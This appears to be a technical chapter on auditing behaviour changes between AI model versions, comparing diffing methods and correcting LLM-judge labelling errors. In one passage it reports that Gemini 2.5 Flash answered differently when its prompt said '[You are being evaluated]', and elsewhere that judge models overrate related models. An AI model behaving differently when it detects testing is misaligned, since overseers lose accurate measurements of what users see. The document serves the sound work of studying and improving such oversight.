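In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both answers, five at a time, proposes axes, and then condenses them to the most common ones. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, act as judges. Each judges every pair twice, with the answers in opposite order, and if its verdict depends on the order, the pair counts as a tie for that judge. The system averages the two judges' scores and rounds halves away from zero, so one judge's verdict decides the result if the other scores the pair as a tie.

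An axis has to pass two filters to stay on the list. The first concerns agreement between the judges, measured by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the judges would agree on half the pairs by chance and they actually agree on 70%, kappa is 0.4. The system drops any axis below 0.2, which in this example means agreement on fewer than 60% of pairs. This threshold is lenient, but most of the axes the researchers list for Llama 3 scored between 0.4 and 0.65.

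The other filter removes axes on which the models hardly differ. The *separability score* is the average score, which equals the share of pairs where A is further along the axis minus the share where B is. For the finding about headings in Gemini's answers, where the shares were 61% and 26%, it would be 0.35. The system discards an axis if its separability score is between -0.05 and 0.05.

This filter would remove the feature the shop most needs to know about. If improper refund promises rise from 2% to 4% of outputs, the separability score is only 0.02, even with perfect judges. On refund messages alone, where the rates are 20% and 40%, the score is 0.20 and the filter keeps the feature. The filter suits a researcher who wants to describe a model's general character. A safety audit should also consider how serious a behaviour is, and may need separate prompts to test for a rare one.

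After filtering, a classifier uses the remaining axes to match answers to models. GPT-4o looks for new axes in the pairs that the classifier gets wrong, and the cycle repeats, usually for three rounds. The researchers found that three to five rounds were enough, because later rounds reduced the errors only slightly.

The main experiment compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. With the open list, source accuracy was 69% after one round, lower than the 72% for a fixed list of ten common axes that GPT-4o had written in advance. It rose to 80% after three rounds, as the system learned from its errors. Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier than those of the other two models, and contained fewer comments on ethics.

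Source accuracy varied by task, from 71% for two models that summarised news articles to 97% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics problems and 99% for two models that described images. For the mathematics test, the researchers kept only problems that both models had solved, because the proposer might otherwise have focused on mistakes and missed differences in style.

### Differences that people noticed

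*VibeCheck* also includes a comparison with human readers, which the LOT experiments lack. In an earlier project, 200 people each read 100 to 200 questions with answers by ChatGPT and by humans, and the researchers condensed their impressions into ten insights. The system found most of these, including ChatGPT's formal tone, its longer answers and its lack of personal anecdotes. Three of the system's top ten axes amounted to the same observation, that ChatGPT's answers are longer and more detailed.

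It missed two of the human insights: that ChatGPT may invent facts, and that it sticks to the literal question where humans pick up hidden meanings. The researchers attribute this to the proposer, GPT-4o, which is likely to share these weaknesses. If the proposer doesn't detect that a fact is invented, it is unlikely to list the invention as a difference.

These omissions matter because companies may well use one of their own models to audit another. If a new version invents more product details, a proposer without access to the shop's catalogue may detect only that the answers have become more specific. A proposer from another company could help with some of the weaknesses that one company's models share. To check facts, the auditor needs a reference or people who know the subject.

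The researchers also acknowledge that repeated runs can produce different axes, that the inexpensive judges are often wrong, and that judges may favour answers from their own model. Labelling is expensive too, because every judge has to compare every pair on every axis.

The two methods differ in ways that affect what an auditor can report:

| | LOT | *VibeCheck* |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a feature | A behaviour that is present or absent, or a count | An axis on which one answer ranks above the other |
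| Removal of features | None | Axes with poor agreement or little separation |
| End of the loop | 20 iterations without a new feature, or a limit on samples | A set number of rounds |
| Result for each feature | A rate for each version | A difference between the versions |

An axis works well for tone, which is hard to mark as present or absent. But if the judges place the new version closer to the generous end of "cautious to generous with refunds", the shop still does not know how often either version breaks its policy. A certificate that limits the increase in improper promises needs rates, which require features that a labeller can mark as present or absent in a single output.

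### Later methods without the loop

Several later methods still use a language model to propose differences but do not depend on classification failures. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the discovery stage of *VibeCheck* as a baseline, in which a language model lists the differences for each prompt and then summarises them in batches. Kempf and colleagues use a similar method. Neither method stops once a classifier is good enough, so an obvious change, such as a new greeting, is less likely to keep other differences off the list.

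*The CoT Encyclopedia*, published at ICLR 2026, describes reasoning more broadly. The method collects many criteria from models' traces, groups them by meaning, and describes the two contrasting ends of each. Human evaluators found the resulting analyses more comprehensive than those from existing methods. The paper also reports that the format of the training data, such as multiple choice or free-form answers, affected reasoning far more than the data's subject matter did. An auditor who knows that an update changed the format of the training data might expect the reasoning to change even on unrelated topics.

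*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) builds its categories without human or model annotation. It divides traces into recurring types of step, which appeared in every model family examined. Three language models then sorted held-out samples into these types with 70% to 76% accuracy. A classifier that used the pattern of steps together with characteristic phrases identified the source model with an average AUC of 0.987. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random trace from the right model above a random trace from another, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a classifier could be an easy first check for changes after an update, but it may distinguish versions by a stock phrase even if their reasoning is the same.

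Fixed taxonomies are still in use. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) labels reasoning steps with six levels that teachers have long used to classify learning tasks, from remembering to creating. These levels would miss the refund promises and the goblins. But LOT produces a new list for each pair of versions, so an auditor tracking a behaviour across several updates has to keep using the same feature with the same exact definition.

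## Proposing differences one at a time

LOT and *VibeCheck* build a list of features and measure how well the whole list distinguishes two versions. Other methods produce separate statements, such as "the new version promises refunds more often", and test each one individually. These statements can overlap. Five findings about headings, lists and sections may describe a single change, so the number of findings is a poor measure of how much an update changed.

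### From single prompts to a general statement

Kempf and colleagues published a procedure of this kind in February 2026. It turns many small observations into a few general statements.

1. **Extract.** Gemini 2.5 Flash reads one prompt with both answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly. For the customer with the 45-day-old kettle, it might write "Model A apologises" and "Model B promises a refund".
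2. **Group.** Software replaces the model names with a neutral placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up together. An embedding model converts each difference into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering program groups those with similar numbers.
3. **Summarise.** Gemini reads each group and writes one short statement that somebody could test, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
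4. **Assign a direction.** The software restores the model names and counts them. If at least 65% of the differences in a group name the same model, the statement is about that model. Otherwise the software discards the group.

A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compares the two answers to each prompt without knowing which model the statement favours. It does this first on the original 1,000 prompts, and any statement its verdicts contradict is dropped. It then tests the remaining statements on the 500 held-out prompts.

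The 65% rule removes noise, but it can also remove a harmful change. Suppose the shop audits 1,000 ordinary messages, 100 of them about refunds. The old version makes an improper promise in 20 of its 100 refund replies, and the new version does so in 40. If these promises occur independently, only the new version makes one in about 32 pairs, and only the old version does in about 12. The new version accounts for 73% of the differences, so the rule keeps the statement. If the new version had instead made 30 improper promises, raising the overall rate from 2% to 3%, the counts would be about 24 and 14, and its share would be 63%. The procedure would then probably discard the statement, even though improper promises had increased by 50%. An auditor could catch such changes by checking the discarded groups for anything serious.

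### Four measures of a finding

Kempf and colleagues score each statement on the held-out prompts, first by frequency and accuracy, the two measures in the table of Gemini findings. If the judge picks the model named in the statement in *R* of *n* pairs and the other model in *W*, then

frequency = (*R* + *W*) / *n*

accuracy = *R* / (*R* + *W*)

Earlier work combined these into one score, which has the same form as *VibeCheck*'s separability score:

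(*R* − *W*) / *n* = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Very different findings can have the same combined score. A behaviour that distinguishes the models in 10% of pairs, always in the stated direction, scores 0.1, and so does one that applies to every pair but goes in the stated direction only 55% of the time. With 500 pairs, the judge would be right 50 times and never wrong in the first case, and right 275 times and wrong 225 times in the second. The first finding might be a rare but dependable change in safety behaviour, while the second is a slight tendency that few users would notice.

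The other two measures are ratings from 1 to 5, averaged over GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4. *Interestingness* is how much the difference would matter to a practitioner or researcher if it were real. The rating covers its impact, its novelty and whether anyone could act on it. The raters are instructed to assume that the statement is true, so a false but alarming statement can score highly. It makes sense to check accuracy first and use interestingness only to decide the reading order.

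*Abstraction* is scored from 1, for single words and punctuation marks, to 5, for broad tendencies such as how a model handles uncertainty. A higher score is not always better. "Produces better responses" is too vague to act on, though "uses the '|' character more often" is too narrow to help most readers. For both ratings, Kempf and colleagues consider the rankings more informative than the absolute scores.

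### Labelling outputs with a sparse autoencoder

The procedure above queries a language model about every pair of answers, which gets expensive. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a cheaper way to find candidate differences, using the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text.

When a language model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that learns to rewrite this list, *x*, as an even longer list, *a*, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to reconstruct the original list from the longer one:

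*a* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the vectors *b* so that the reconstruction *x̂* is close to *x*, while a penalty discourages non-zero entries in *a*. The function σ is fixed and nonlinear. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to correspond to a concept people recognise, such as dogs. To name an entry, a language model reads ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, and describes what the first ten have in common.

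One "reader" model reads the outputs of both versions. The reader does not have to be related to either version, so the method works even when a company keeps its model's internals secret. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with an autoencoder of 65,536 entries. The software records which entries become active for each output. It then subtracts each entry's frequency in the old version's outputs from its frequency in the new version's and picks out the largest differences. A language model improves the names of the top 200 entries and summarises them in up to ten statements, which a judge checks against the outputs.

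In the researchers' comparisons, proposing differences with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as using a taxonomy. The saving is largest when the auditor compares many versions, because they can reuse the labels from earlier outputs.

The researchers also compared five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each generation gave more nuanced explanations that mentioned trade-offs or criticisms. From GPT-4.1 onwards, the models also began to offer follow-ups tailored to the conversation. To find changes that depend on the prompt, the researchers looked for concepts in prompts that increasingly occurred together with concepts in answers. The results suggested that newer models personify objects more when they play a character. To test this, they had GPT-4o write 185 role-play prompts. GPT-5 personified objects in almost every answer.

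Another comparison changed only the system prompt. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming tasks, with and without the line "[You are being evaluated]". The share of answers showing structured thinking was 19 percentage points higher with the line. An auditor whose system prompt mentions testing may therefore measure behaviour that customers never see.

The method can only find concepts that the autoencoder has learned and somebody has named. The researchers found names for 61,521 of the 65,536 entries. They suggest the others may be missing because Goodfire, which released the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features. Those are the concepts a safety audit most needs, so an auditor should check what is missing before relying on such a tool.

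Methods that record only whether a concept appears can also miss differences in how much text models write. When Kempf and colleagues compared the small Qwen model with its copy trained on risky financial advice, the copy's answers averaged 68 tokens and the original's averaged 496. Only the method based on language models reported this difference.

### Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and its September 2025 preview. They changed the autoencoder method slightly by giving the reader the prompt as well as the answer and asking for 40 statements instead of 10.

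Both methods found the increase in tables that the text search confirmed, but they described it differently. The language model wrote that the preview uses tables to present organised information, a description that scored 3.0 for abstraction. The autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text, and its description scored 1.33.

Only the autoencoder method produced an explicit finding that the preview used more mathematical notation, with a frequency of 18.8% and an accuracy of 78.7%. A search for equations in LaTeX, a format for typesetting mathematics, supported this finding. They appeared in 11.1% of the preview's answers and 5.2% of the stable release's. The language model's output included this change only indirectly, in statements that the stable release lacked advanced formatting.

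These were some of the clearer findings. Averaged over all findings, accuracy was 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the autoencoder method, compared with more than 87% for both methods on the models that researchers had deliberately retrained. An accuracy of 50% would mean no difference, so many of the Gemini findings describe weak tendencies. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the releases differ in ways that are subtler or depend more on context. Audits of ordinary updates will probably give results closer to the Gemini results than to those from the retrained models.

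*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the autoencoder found larger differences than language models did. Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method, scored frequency and accuracy separately, and found the two methods about equally good overall. They recommend the autoencoder for details of wording and formatting, and language models for broader changes such as tone or length. In both methods, though, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the statements and judged them. A judge from another company would have been more independent, especially as the models under study were also Gemini models.

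Some methods need access to more than the models' outputs. Kempf and colleagues also looked for places where the two releases' next-token probabilities differed most, but they mostly found formatting habits. Other tools compare the models' internals, including one from Anthropic that works on models with different architectures. Crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn from two models at once, can pick out concepts that only one model has. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these concepts tend to be hard to interpret. A company can use such tools on its own models, but outside auditors often have only the outputs.

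### One statement per topic

Pope and colleagues designed their method, published in May 2026, for changes that may affect only one topic. The proposer, GPT-5, writes one statement of up to about 100 words for each topic and is instructed to focus more on content than style.

If one obvious change affects every topic, the proposer could describe it repeatedly. To prevent this, a language model regularly summarises the themes that earlier statements have covered, and the proposer is instructed to look for something else. When Pope and colleagues removed this step, more statements passed the later check (124 instead of 117 in one comparison and 18 instead of nine in another), but their wording overlapped slightly more. For an audit, fewer but more varied findings are probably more useful.

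A cheaper model, the discriminator, then tests each statement. It is given the statement and one held-out prompt with its answer, but not which version wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one version rather than the other. If the statement is useful, the two versions' answers get different scores. The researchers measure this difference by AUC and count a statement as confirmed if its AUC is significantly above 0.5, the level of guessing, after correcting for testing many statements.

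They applied the method to three changes:

- **Reasoning distillation:** Llama 3.1 8B and a copy trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.
- **Knowledge editing:** Llama 3 8B and the copy with ten edited facts.
- **Unlearning:** Llama 2 7B and a copy trained to forget the Harry Potter books.

The prompt sets were Persona (statements about personality and beliefs), BOLD (prompts designed to elicit stereotypes) and TruthfulQA (questions about misconceptions). The results are averages over three runs.

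| Change | Prompt set | Confirmed statements | AUC on the same topic | AUC on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 108 of 135 | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| Reasoning distillation | BOLD | 25.3 of 50 | 0.703 | 0.636 |
| Reasoning distillation | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 41 of 135 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 37.3 of 50 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
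| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 12.7 of 15 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 0 of 135 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 10 of 50 | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 0.7 of 15 | 0.578 | 0.536 |

The distilled model stayed on topic better than the original, described itself more often as an AI without personal goals, and rejected harm more consistently. According to the summary of themes, it also occasionally brought in the Chinese government's perspective. On statements about narcissism, the likelihood of agreement changed by only 0.04 on a standard test, but the free-form answers were very different. The original bluntly agreed or disagreed and digressed into anecdotes, while the distilled model analysed each statement step by step. The proposer's description of this difference had an AUC of 0.90.

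Comparing the last two columns helps show how far a finding applies. When asked to complete sentences about entertainers, the original Llama 3 mostly described their careers. The model with edited facts often described them as political exiles, prisoners or assassination victims, with links to Albania or the USSR. The statement describing this difference had an AUC of 0.877 on its own topic but only 0.555 on others, so reporting it as a general change in the model would be misleading.

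For unlearning, the result depended on the prompt set. An auditor with only the Persona prompts would have found no differences. With BOLD, a set of prompts for facts about real people and organisations, the audit confirmed an average of ten differences. The retrained model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. None of the ten statements mentioned Harry Potter, so the auditor would not have needed to know what the training was for.

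The differences were faint, though, with a highest AUC of 0.644. The number confirmed also depended on the discriminator. Over all three prompt sets, the tests confirmed ten unlearning statements with the original discriminator, one with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two with GPT-5-nano. For reasoning distillation, the totals were much closer, at 158, 160 and 134. A large change seems to show up with any reasonable discriminator, but an auditor who finds little or nothing should try a second one.

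A confirmed statement can also contain errors. One statement about the distilled model covers its step-by-step reasoning, emphasis on transparency, refusal of unethical aims and views on profit. The discriminator could identify the version from the reasoning alone, and the statement would then pass even if the part about profit were wrong. Pope and colleagues accept that a successful test does not confirm every clause. If the shop's auditor gets a statement like "the new version is friendlier and promises more refunds", they should split it into two features and label each separately.

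To deal with overlapping statements, the researchers have the discriminator score every statement on the same set of answers. They group statements whose scores rise and fall together, and the report shows one statement from each of at most eight groups. This can reveal that two differently worded statements pick out the same answers.

Each statement cost about $0.09 on average, so the 200 statements in one full comparison cost about $18, excluding the cost of producing the answers. Most of that went on the proposer and the model that summarises themes, because the discriminator is much cheaper to run, even though it reads far more text than the proposer. The shop could easily afford to repeat the audit with a second discriminator.

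### Agents that write their own prompts

All these methods use prompts chosen beforehand. In 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind described *diffing agents*, language models that write their own prompts as they investigate. Each agent starts with one of 50 ordinary requests, such as one for a haiku about a rainy Monday morning, but may move on to any subject. It has up to ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. It sees the answers but not the models' reasoning.

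The instructions set out an investigation in stages:

1. Assume that the models are identical, and look for evidence strong enough to reject this at the 5% significance level.
2. Try varied prompts, and request several answers to each to see how much a model varies by itself.
3. When a pattern appears, test it on different prompts and actively look for cases where it fails.
4. Run several final checks. Report the difference only if it survives, and otherwise report that there was none.

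The instructions also warn the agent about confirmation bias and small samples. A finding has to state what the difference is and when it occurs.

Google DeepMind ran 50 agents on each of three pairs of Gemini models, which produced nearly 50 findings per pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro then picked the three most interesting for each pair, including these:

- When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused requests for help with weapons or severe violence, it often added contact details for suicide helplines. Gemini 3 Pro added them only if the user mentioned self-harm.
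- Asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often called them Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about men and women with varied names.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ended every response with a line break, even when told not to. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did not.

A broad prompt set could easily miss the first two differences. A thousand everyday conversations may contain very few requests for weapons, but an agent that notices one odd helpline can immediately ask about explosives, poisons and self-harm to find out what triggers it. The shop's agent might see a single improper refund promise and then vary the age of the kettle, its price and the customer's mood. It might find that the new version gives in when customers threaten to leave a bad review. In tests with known answers, however, the agents were generally better at identifying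 a behaviour than its trigger, so any trigger they report needs checking too.

This freedom makes the statistics harder, because the agent decides what to test after seeing some of the answers and also decides when to stop. Suppose it requests five answers from each of two identical models and notices a feature in all five from one and none from the other. If the feature normally occurs in half of all answers, the chance of this split is 1 in 512, which looks like strong evidence. But an agent that compares the answers on 200 independent features of this kind has a 32% chance of finding at least one such split. The instructions ask the agent to test the pattern on new prompts, which greatly reduces this problem. But the 5% level is also only an instruction, and no separate calculation enforces it.

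Google DeepMind reports that false alarms were rare when the two models were identical and that spot checks supported the findings on real pairs. The team expects a separate validation agent would reduce false alarms further. The shop could also treat each finding as a hypothesis to test. It would write new prompts that meet the stated condition and similar prompts that do not, then collect answers from both versions. A labeller would check the answers for the behaviour without knowing which version wrote them.

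Even a confirmed finding doesn't show how often customers will encounter the behaviour, because the agent's prompts are not a sample of real use. If the new version always gives in to threats of a bad review, the effect on the shop depends on how many customers make such threats. The auditor has to estimate that number from ordinary messages.

### Choosing a method

Separate statements suit an auditor who wants to know what has changed and can follow up on each answer. A joint taxonomy is better when every output needs the same set of labels, for example to see which behaviours occur together or to track them over several updates. An auditor can combine the two by collecting statements with one or more of these methods, splitting them into single features and adding those features to the taxonomy.

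| Need | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A first look at an update, using real conversations | Differences for each prompt, grouped and summarised by a language model | May discard a behaviour that both versions show |
| Small changes in wording or format, or comparisons of many versions | Sparse autoencoder with a reader model | Finds only concepts the autoencoder has learned |
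| Changes confined to particular topics | One statement per topic, tested by a discriminator | Statements may combine several claims |
| Rare behaviours and the conditions that trigger them | Agent that writes its own prompts | Needs a separate test and gives no rate for ordinary use |
| A measure of how easily the versions can be told apart | Joint taxonomy with a classifier | May stop before it has listed every change |
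| The same behaviours tracked over several updates | Taxonomy with fixed definitions | Misses behaviours that are not on the list |

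## Labelling the outputs and measuring the labelling errors

The labeller now has to decide which of the 18 features on the shop's list each held-out output shows. Labelling errors directly affect the reported rates, so the auditor has to measure these errors as well as try to prevent them.

### Writing definitions and freezing the taxonomy

A phrase such as "promises a refund the policy does not allow" leaves room for disagreement. One labeller might count "I'll ask my manager about a refund", and another might count a voucher. A labeller that hasn't seen the policy can only guess what it allows. A usable definition settles these cases in advance:

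- The feature is present if the answer tells the customer they will get money back and the policy, printed below, does not entitle them to it.
- It is absent if the answer only explains the policy, offers to ask a colleague, or offers a voucher or replacement.
- To mark the feature as present, the labeller must quote the sentence that makes the promise.

Two people can test the definition by separately labelling the same 50 outputs. They can then discuss each disagreement, rewrite the definition and try again on outputs they haven't yet labelled. All the outputs used for this should be ones the proposer has already read, so that the held-out ones stay unused.

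Labelling hedged wording needs particular care. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims and asked seven language models whether each claim went beyond its evidence. The models kept their verdict for 94.5% of the edits that preserved the meaning, but changed it for only 31.9% of those that altered the meaning. They were worse at noticing when an edit made a claim more definite than when it made the claim cover more cases. A labeller with this weakness could easily confuse "we may be able to refund you" with "we will refund you", so the definition should include examples of both.

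Longer instructions can change the kind of mistakes a labeller makes in ways that an auditor would miss by looking only at accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models decide whether answers to 600 difficult exam questions were correct, with the right answer supplied. Accuracy was 96.6% with the shortest prompt and 96.0% with the longest. But false positives, where a model accepted a wrong answer, fell from about 330 to 249 in 12,000 verdicts, while false negatives rose from about 76 to 226.

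The number of features the labeller considers at once also matters. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), models graded essays on five separate skills, and a general impression of the essay tended to influence all five scores. Requesting each score separately roughly halved this effect. Labelling 18 features separately costs more, but it is probably worthwhile for the serious ones.

The auditor then freezes the taxonomy, the labeller and the labeller's prompt before the final labelling. If a definition changed during labelling, the earlier and later labels would measure different things. An auditor who kept adjusting definitions after seeing the results could also produce a difference by trial and error. Measured error rates apply only to the set-up that produced them. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, argues that changing the label scheme or the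 labelling model requires validating the labels again.

### Choosing how to label

The shop's certificate needs rates, so its auditor labels single outputs. If an auditor compares pairs instead, the order can affect the verdict, because language models tend to favour the first answer. Like *VibeCheck*, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. With single outputs, the auditor should shuffle the two versions' outputs together, so that any change in the labeller's service during the run affects both versions.

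For a behaviour such as promising a refund, the labeller only needs to record whether it is present. For long reasoning traces, the LOT results suggested that counting how often a behaviour occurs is more informative. But a count can be wrong by any amount, so the false positive and false negative rates are no longer enough to describe the labeller's errors.

The labeller should not know which version wrote an output. Even with the version's name removed, the output's style may still affect the labels. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests whether models treat countries in a conflict differently, checked for a similar problem by hiding the countries' names from its labeller, and the scores barely changed. The shop's auditor could cut the new version's usual greeting from a sample of outputs, relabel them, and see whether any other labels change.

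Several labellers can be better than one if they make different mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that when models rated the sentiment or toxicity of sentences, averaging the ratings of three different models reduced bias by 35% to 37%, and adding more models helped little. Sunkavalli found that running the same model repeatedly makes scores more stable but no more accurate. At least one labeller should come from a company that made neither version, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrated the accuracy of related models.

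### Why agreement is not enough

Labellers can agree without being right. If two labellers each marked a random 6% of outputs as showing a behaviour, they would agree on about 89% of all outputs, because both usually marked the behaviour absent. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 models and 541,000 judgments, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement for every model.

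Cohen's kappa, which *VibeCheck* uses in its filter, corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. Two labellers that both mark exactly the outputs that contain the word "refund" would have a kappa of 1, even if many of those outputs didn't show the behaviour being labelled. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 between two OpenAI models that sorted criticisms of research papers into categories. The models may share mistakes, which limits how much this result can reassure an auditor.

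There is evidence that models share biases that people lack. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of an answer's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Adding another model would not reveal this difference. Correlation with human scores can also miss large errors. Sunkavalli's 12 graders had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores on 977 Portuguese essays, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

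Accuracy also depends heavily on how clear the cases are. Across all their prompts, Vaugrante and Hagendorff report 96.5% accuracy overall but only 64.4% on 47 ambiguous answers, ranging from 34% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81% for gpt-oss 120b. The overall figure is also somewhat inflated because, for the other 553 answers, the researchers took the labellers' own verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed. An update may well make the most difference to borderline outputs, for instance if the assistant starts to phrase its offers more firmly.

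### Measuring the two error rates

To find out how often the labeller is wrong, people label a sample of the same outputs without seeing the labeller's labels or the version names. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the labeller's true and false positive rates by comparing its labels with the human ones.

Suppose the shop's staff label 400 random outputs from the old version and find eight improper refund promises. The labeller marks seven of the eight, so its estimated true positive rate is 88%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 98%. It also marks 20 of the other 392, a false positive rate of 5.1%, with an interval from 3.3% to 7.7%. Even a fairly large random sample contains few examples of a rare behaviour, so the estimate of the true positive rate is imprecise.

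The auditor could add more refund messages to the sample, but would then have to report them separately or weight them by their real share, because the labeller's error rates may be different for those messages. For example, if all its false positives occur in the tenth of messages that concern refunds, an overall false-positive rate of 5% means a rate of about 61% among refund messages. The choice of sample can also change the measured accuracy considerably. In Crayton's results for one type of prompt, 67% of the labeller's positive labels were right in a sample chosen for its difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

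People make labelling mistakes too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports that two experts agreed on 89.3% of 84 web-browsing tasks when judging whether an AI agent had succeeded. For a feature as consequential as a refund promise, two people should label each output independently and settle disagreements using the written definition.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

The labeller marks two kinds of output: those that have the feature and those that only seem to. In 1,000 outputs from the shop's old version, 20 contain an improper promise, and the labeller marks 85% of them, or 17. It also marks 5% of the other 980, or 49. The observed rate is therefore 66 in 1,000, or 6.6%, although the true rate is 2%. In general,

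observed rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

which is the same as

observed rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true rate

For the new version, the true rate of 4% gives a measured rate of 5% + 80% × 4% = 8.2%. The behaviour has doubled, but its measured rate has risen by only about a quarter, from 6.6% to 8.2%. About three quarters of the old version's marked outputs contain no improper promise.

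Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For the shop, the corrected rates are (6.6% − 5%) / 80% = 2% and (8.2% − 5%) / 80% = 4%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models.

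The denominator, known as Youden's index, measures how well the labeller separates outputs with the feature from those without it. When the index is small, dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the other numbers. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.25 points with an index of 0.8 and 10 points with an index of 0.1.

The corrected rate can be negative because it is calculated from estimates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a labeller with a false positive rate of 3.2% (3/94) and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. The researchers also varied the two error rates when calculating confidence intervals, because they had estimated both rates from small samples.

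The correction fails when the labeller finds nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, reports a batch with no flagged defects, although people had confirmed 23.

### When the errors differ between versions

So far, the labeller has made the same errors on both versions. This makes the change look smaller but doesn't reverse it. Errors that differ between versions are more dangerous because they can make a change appear when none happened.

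Suppose improper refund promises stay at 2% after the update, but the new version is warmer and often writes "we'll make this right". The labeller sometimes mistakes this for a promise, so its false positive rate rises from 5% to 7%. The observed rate then rises from 6.6% to 7% + 78% × 2% = 8.6%. This increase of about 2 points is larger than the 1.6 points that a real doubling would produce if the labeller's error rates had not changed. Correcting both versions with the old error rates exaggerates the change further, because it puts the new version's rate at about 4.5%.

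Labelling errors can also hide a real change. If the true rate of promises doubles to 4% but the new version's clearer wording lowers the false positive rate to 3%, the observed rate falls from 6.6% to 6.3%.

Li gives a formula that separates the real change from the labelling error:

observed change = (old true positive rate − old false positive rate) × true change + (change in true positive rate) × new true rate + (change in false positive rate) × (1 − new true rate)

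For a rare behaviour, the last term matters most. If 4% of outputs have the feature, a three-point difference in the false positive rate shifts the observed change by almost three points, while the same difference in the true positive rate shifts it by about 0.1. For common behaviours, both rates matter. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), 65% of the new version's outputs are correct, 2 points more than the old version's. If the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise correct outputs from the new version than from the old one, the measured change is a loss of 0.25 points.

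A labeller with a good overall score can still make more errors on some groups of outputs than on others. Crayton tested models with questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and compared how often they made unsupported claims under different follow-up prompts. The labeller's F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts. With 48 outputs per prompt, some of that spread could be chance. In a larger test on 300 matched cases, an apparent increase of 9.3 points between two prompts fell to 2.3 points when a second, more careful language model did the labelling. Crayton compared prompts, but unequal errors distort comparisons between model versions in the same way.

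### Whether shared biases cancel out

A labeller's biases matter less in a comparison if both of its error rates are the same for the old and new versions. The last two terms of Li's formula are then zero, and the observed change is the true change multiplied by Youden's index. As long as the index is positive, an auditor who only wants to know the direction of a change does not need to correct the observed rates.

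The same labeller can have different overall error rates on the two versions, even if it treats them alike on every prompt, because the versions may show the behaviour on different prompts. For example, the new version might make a larger share of its refund promises in long, complicated conversations, where they are harder to spot.

Li tested the assumption on updates to coding agents, which fix problems in software. Three language models read the agents' proposed fixes for 250 problems and judged whether each one worked, and Li used software tests to determine the right answers. The false positive rate of one labeller, GPT-6 Sol, ranged from 2% to 69% across 35 agents, with a median of 40%. Li compared each labeller's errors on 20 pairs of versions and detected unequal error in 32 of the 60 comparisons. If the labellers had treated the versions alike, Li would have detected unequal error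 in about 1% of comparisons.

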